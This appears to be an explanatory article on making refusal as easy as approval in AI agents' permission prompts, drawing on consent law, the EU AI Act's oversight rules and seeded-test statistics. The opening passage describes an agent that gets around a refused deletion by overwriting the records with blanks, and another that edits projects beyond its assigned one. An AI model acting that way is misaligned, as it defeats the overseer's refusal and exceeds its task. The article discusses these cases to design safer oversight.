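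An agent told not to delete some customer records might overwrite them with blanks instead. But if it treats every refusal as a ban on the whole approach, it may abandon useful work, and the risk of losing that work pushes the reviewer towards yes.

Limiting what an agent can access doesn't always keep it within its task. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

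### One prompt, redesigned

Suppose a user tells an agent to "tidy the customer database before we move it on Friday". The agent decides to delete the records of customers who haven't ordered anything since 2021. The prompt reads "Delete old customer records to continue?" It has a large "Continue" button, an "Always allow" button and a small "Cancel" link that ends the whole job. Six changes would make refusal as available as approval:

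1. Describe the effect. The prompt now reads "Permanently delete 4,200 customer records. 38 belong to customers with open refund claims. There is no backup." Software outside the agent supplies the numbers.
2. Make the two main answers equal. "Delete 4,200 records" and "Keep the records" have the same size and colour, and each takes one click. Neither is preselected. "Always allow" disappears, because it would cover records that nobody has looked at.
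3. Separate refusing from stopping. Below "Keep the records", the prompt says "The agent will continue with the other five jobs." If the move really can't go ahead until someone deals with the old records, the prompt should say that instead.
4. Offer something narrower. The user can archive the records for 90 days or delete only the 4,162 without a refund claim.
5. Let the user ask. "Ask a question" puts the deletion on hold while the agent explains, for example, why it chose 2021 as the cut-off.
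6. Add a way to stop everything. "Stop the task" halts all work and lists which steps the agent has finished, which it has half finished and which it hasn't started.

The options then have these effects:

| Option | Old records | Other jobs | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve once | Deleted | Continue | Ask again before any other deletion |
| Refuse and continue | Kept | Continue | Nothing that removes these records by another route |
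| Narrow the action | Only the chosen change happens | Continue | Leave the remaining records alone |
| Ask a question | Kept for now | Continue | Answer, then show the request again |
| Stop | Kept | Stop | Nothing until the user restarts it |

The survey suggests that people would use the extra detail on a deletion prompt. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions, 69.2% said they were less likely to allow an agent to delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action and how. One interviewee usually responded to a deletion request by asking the agent why, then doing the deletion personally if there was a good reason.

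In this design, a refusal applies to the effect of an action, so the agent can't overwrite the records either. That is the safer interpretation when an action is permanent, and the agent can still ask about an alternative such as archiving. This is difficult to enforce because a script's name may not show that it deletes records. The simplest method is to remove the agent's write access to those records for the rest of the task, but this also blocks harmless edits.

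The narrower options can also mislead reviewers. If an agent first asks to delete 4,202 records, deleting 4,162 can look like a reasonable compromise, even if none should be deleted. The software should therefore treat a narrowed action as a new proposal and show its exact effect before running it.

Five options also take longer to read than two. The prompt could put "Delete 4,200 records" and "Keep the records" in the top row and the other three in a smaller row below. Nobody has tested whether this layout leads to better decisions.

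### What consent law requires

Several laws come close to requiring equal refusal, but they protect different people:

| Rule | Whose decision it concerns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 7(3) | A person who has consented to the use of their data | Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing |
| French cookie decisions | A website visitor | Refusing must be as easy as accepting |
| California's "symmetry in choice" rule | A consumer | The more private choice must not be harder or slower |
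| AI Act, Article 14 | A person overseeing a high-risk AI system | They must be able to disregard or override the output |

Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers withdrawing consent, and the closest equivalent in an agent is withdrawing a standing permission. If one click on "Always allow" grants access to a folder, one click should be enough to end it. Claude Cowork would have failed that standard when Michael and Roesner tested it, because they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder.

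In January 2022, the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The decisions concerned the number of steps and the visibility of the refusal option, and experiments with cookie banners suggest that both affect what people choose.

California's rule is the most specific about design. The text in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* implements the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). It bans a path to the more private choice that is "longer or more difficult or time-consuming" than the alternative, and gives examples that would apply equally well to an approval prompt:

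- "Accept All" beside "More Information" is unequal, because refusing takes extra steps.
- "Yes" beside "Ask me later" is unequal, because the person can't say no and can expect the question again.
- Switching from "Yes, No" to "No, Yes" partway through is confusing.
- Making people click through disruptive screens before they can opt out interferes with their choice.

A company can break the rule without meaning to, because the test is whether a design substantially impairs people's choice, and the designer's intent is only one factor. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent, as the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-02* (2024) also stresses. Nothing comparable happens when a slanted prompt leads a reviewer to approve an agent's action, because a court can treat consent to tracking as void but can't reverse an action such as sending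 an email.

California amended its CCPA regulations with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *California Finalizes Updates to Existing CCPA Regulations*. Under the current rules, as summarized in Traverse Legal's *CCPA 2026 Regulations*, a business still can't make the privacy-protective choice harder, slower or less visible than the alternative.

None of these laws was written for agents, and they don't cover most approval prompts. They govern what a company may do with a person's data once that person agrees. A reviewer who tells an agent to delete customer records is giving an instruction about other people's data, so privacy law protects the customers rather than the reviewer.

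A prompt that asks a consumer for access to their inbox is closer to what the laws cover, because the agent's provider may then handle their personal data. Even then, any answer the consumer freely gives is valid. The laws protect the freedom to choose but don't help anyone recognise a dangerous action.

### What oversight law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about catching a system's mistakes. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the Act requires overseers to be able to monitor a system, interpret its outputs, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what it produces, and to stay alert to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

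The article doesn't say that overriding a system must be as easy as accepting its output. A prompt with one click to approve and five to refuse would give the overseer the power to refuse, but refusing would take more steps than approving and probably more time. Telling overseers about automation bias won't remove that difference. The Commission could address it in the guidelines it must write on this part of the Act.

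Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so one person's refusal is enough to prevent action. The requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

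Although Article 14 is part of a law in force, it doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by EU product safety law.
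- 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities.

Other high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless their design later changes significantly. The two-person rule therefore applies to nobody until December 2027. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that tidies a customer database probably would not.

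Neither consent law nor the AI Act neatly fits a person who uses an agent at work. They want the task done, like a consumer who wants to use a website, but they also have to protect other people from the agent's mistakes. A company that builds approval prompts could make refusing take no more effort than approving, an idea from consent law, and give the person the power to override the agent, an idea from the AI Act, since neither is sufficient alone.

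### Should refusing be easier than approving?

Making approval and refusal take equal effort makes sense if wrong approvals and wrong refusals do similar harm. But when an action is permanent, a wrong approval usually does much more harm than a wrong refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, which would deliberately make approving harder than refusing.

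California's rule would allow this despite its name. It stops companies from making the protective choice harder, but not from making it easier.

The value of the extra step depends on how many legitimate requests it blocks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deletion requests are unsafe, and an extra confirmation lowers the approval rate from 40% to 30% for unsafe requests and from 95% to 90% for legitimate ones. It would then prevent two unsafe deletions and 49 legitimate ones, so it is worthwhile only if an unsafe deletion does more than about 25 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If each wrong refusal wastes ten minutes, an unsafe deletion would have to do the equivalent of at least four hours of harm. Losing customer records without a backup would easily exceed this, but deleting files that the user can restore from a recycle bin would not.

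There are two good objections to leaning towards refusal. Keeping something can also do irreversible harm, for example if the law requires a company to delete old customer data by a certain date. And people who find approval tedious may turn the prompts off or give the agent blanket permission.

At a minimum, approving and refusing should therefore take equal effort in every prompt. Only actions that are both harmful and hard to undo should need an extra step to approve, and the prompt should explain that step ("This can't be undone, so please confirm the number of records"). Making the action reversible is better where possible. If the agent archives the records instead of deleting them, approving is less dangerous and the extra step isn't needed.

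### A test plan

A company can test most of this before release and keep testing in daily use.

1. Randomise the button positions. Half the reviewers see "Approve" on the left and half see it on the right. Each person keeps the same order throughout, because changing it between prompts would cause accidental clicks. If people approve more when "Approve" is on the left, position is influencing their decisions.

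2. Time both paths. Tell testers which answer to give, then measure how long each takes from the moment the prompt appears until the answer takes effect. Times from ordinary use are misleading, because people who refuse have often spent longer thinking. If instructed testers need two seconds to approve and nine to refuse, the difference of seven seconds comes from the interface.

3. Place seeded tests among real requests. Some should be unsafe and others acceptable, and none should be able to run even if the reviewer approves. Without acceptable ones, a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

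4. Follow what happens after a refusal. In a copy of the database, refuse a deletion 100 times and count how often the records disappear anyway. In real use, record how often a refused request returns, how often the rest of the task gets finished and whether anyone asks the reviewer to justify saying no.

5. Report both approval rates. Give the unsafe and legitimate approval rates for each version of the prompt, with the number of requests behind them. Count every request shown, including those that expired or led to a question, or the rates will leave out the hardest cases.

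The plan needs a lot of data to detect moderate effects. Suppose one button order raises the unsafe approval rate from 30% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, a company would need about 360 seeded unsafe requests for each order, and more if the same few people answer them all.

Airport security has used seeded tests for years. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught the item. The EDPS recommends the method for keeping overseers alert but gives no figures on how much it helps. Agent actions are also harder to judge than luggage. A screener can recognize a knife in any bag, but the email with report.csv is unsafe only because of what the user said and where the rows came from.

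### Why a perfect score on 20 tests proves little

Suppose a reviewer sees 20 unsafe seeded requests and refuses them all. Their true miss rate, p, could still be well above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

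This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. A reviewer who misses about one unsafe request in seven would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time. More tests narrow the range:

| Unsafe tests, all refused | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single miss in 20 tests raises the bound to 21.6%. By the same arithmetic, if the records are intact after all 100 refusals in the fourth step of the test plan, the agent could still be getting around up to 3% of such refusals.

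Testing each person 300 times is rarely practical. If one prompt in 50 is an unsafe test, a reviewer has to answer 1,000 prompts to complete 20 tests and 15,000 to complete 300. A company can instead combine a team's results, but the average can hide a weak reviewer. If ten people each pass all 20 tests, the upper bound on their average miss rate is about 1.5%, so nine of them could miss nothing while the tenth misses 14% of unsafe prompts.

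The bound also applies only to requests like those tested. A reviewer who reliably refuses "Delete all customer records" may still approve an email whose attachment breaks a restriction, so the tests should include violations that are visible only in the agent's earlier steps.

### Surveillance and gaming

Seeded tests record how attentive each reviewer is, and a manager might use that record to discipline people. Punishing any miss in 20 tests would be unfair, because a reviewer who misses only 5% of unsafe requests has a 64% chance of missing at least one.

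Punishment would also change how people answer. If reviewers lose their bonus for missing a test but face no penalty for refusing a good request, they will refuse at the slightest doubt. Refusal would then be easier than approval, but only because reviewers fear the penalty. A low legitimate approval rate would reveal this, which is another reason to report that rate.

When someone misses a test, the company should look at the prompt and the workload before it blames the person. The EDPS similarly recommends that accident investigators ask why a system produced more alerts than its operator could manage. Employees should know in advance that tests exist, what the company records and who sees the results. Reporting results only for teams would remove most of the threat, but the company might then overlook someone who needs training. The EDPS also recommends involving workers' representatives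 in designing systems that manage people's work, and it would make sense to involve them in designing the tests too.

A fake request to empty a personal bank account could frighten someone who uses an agent on their own, so a product should run such tests only if the user has agreed to them, and should reveal each one as soon as the user answers.

Reviewers can learn to recognise tests. If every fake request names an invented supplier or lacks a log, people can refuse those and approve everything else. They may also warn their colleagues. Tests are harder to spot if the company builds them from real past requests and changes one fact, such as the recipient. A product team can also cheat by making its tests so obvious that any approval prompt would look safe. An outside auditor should therefore choose some of the tests, or at least inspect them.

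The best check on gaming is to have someone else review a random sample of real approvals afterwards. If reviewers catch 95% of the seeded requests but the sample keeps showing unsafe actions they approved, the tests are too easy or too recognisable. Sampling can't prevent the unsafe actions it finds, because they have already run. The sample also needs to be large when unsafe actions are rare. If one approval in 1,000 is unsafe, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.
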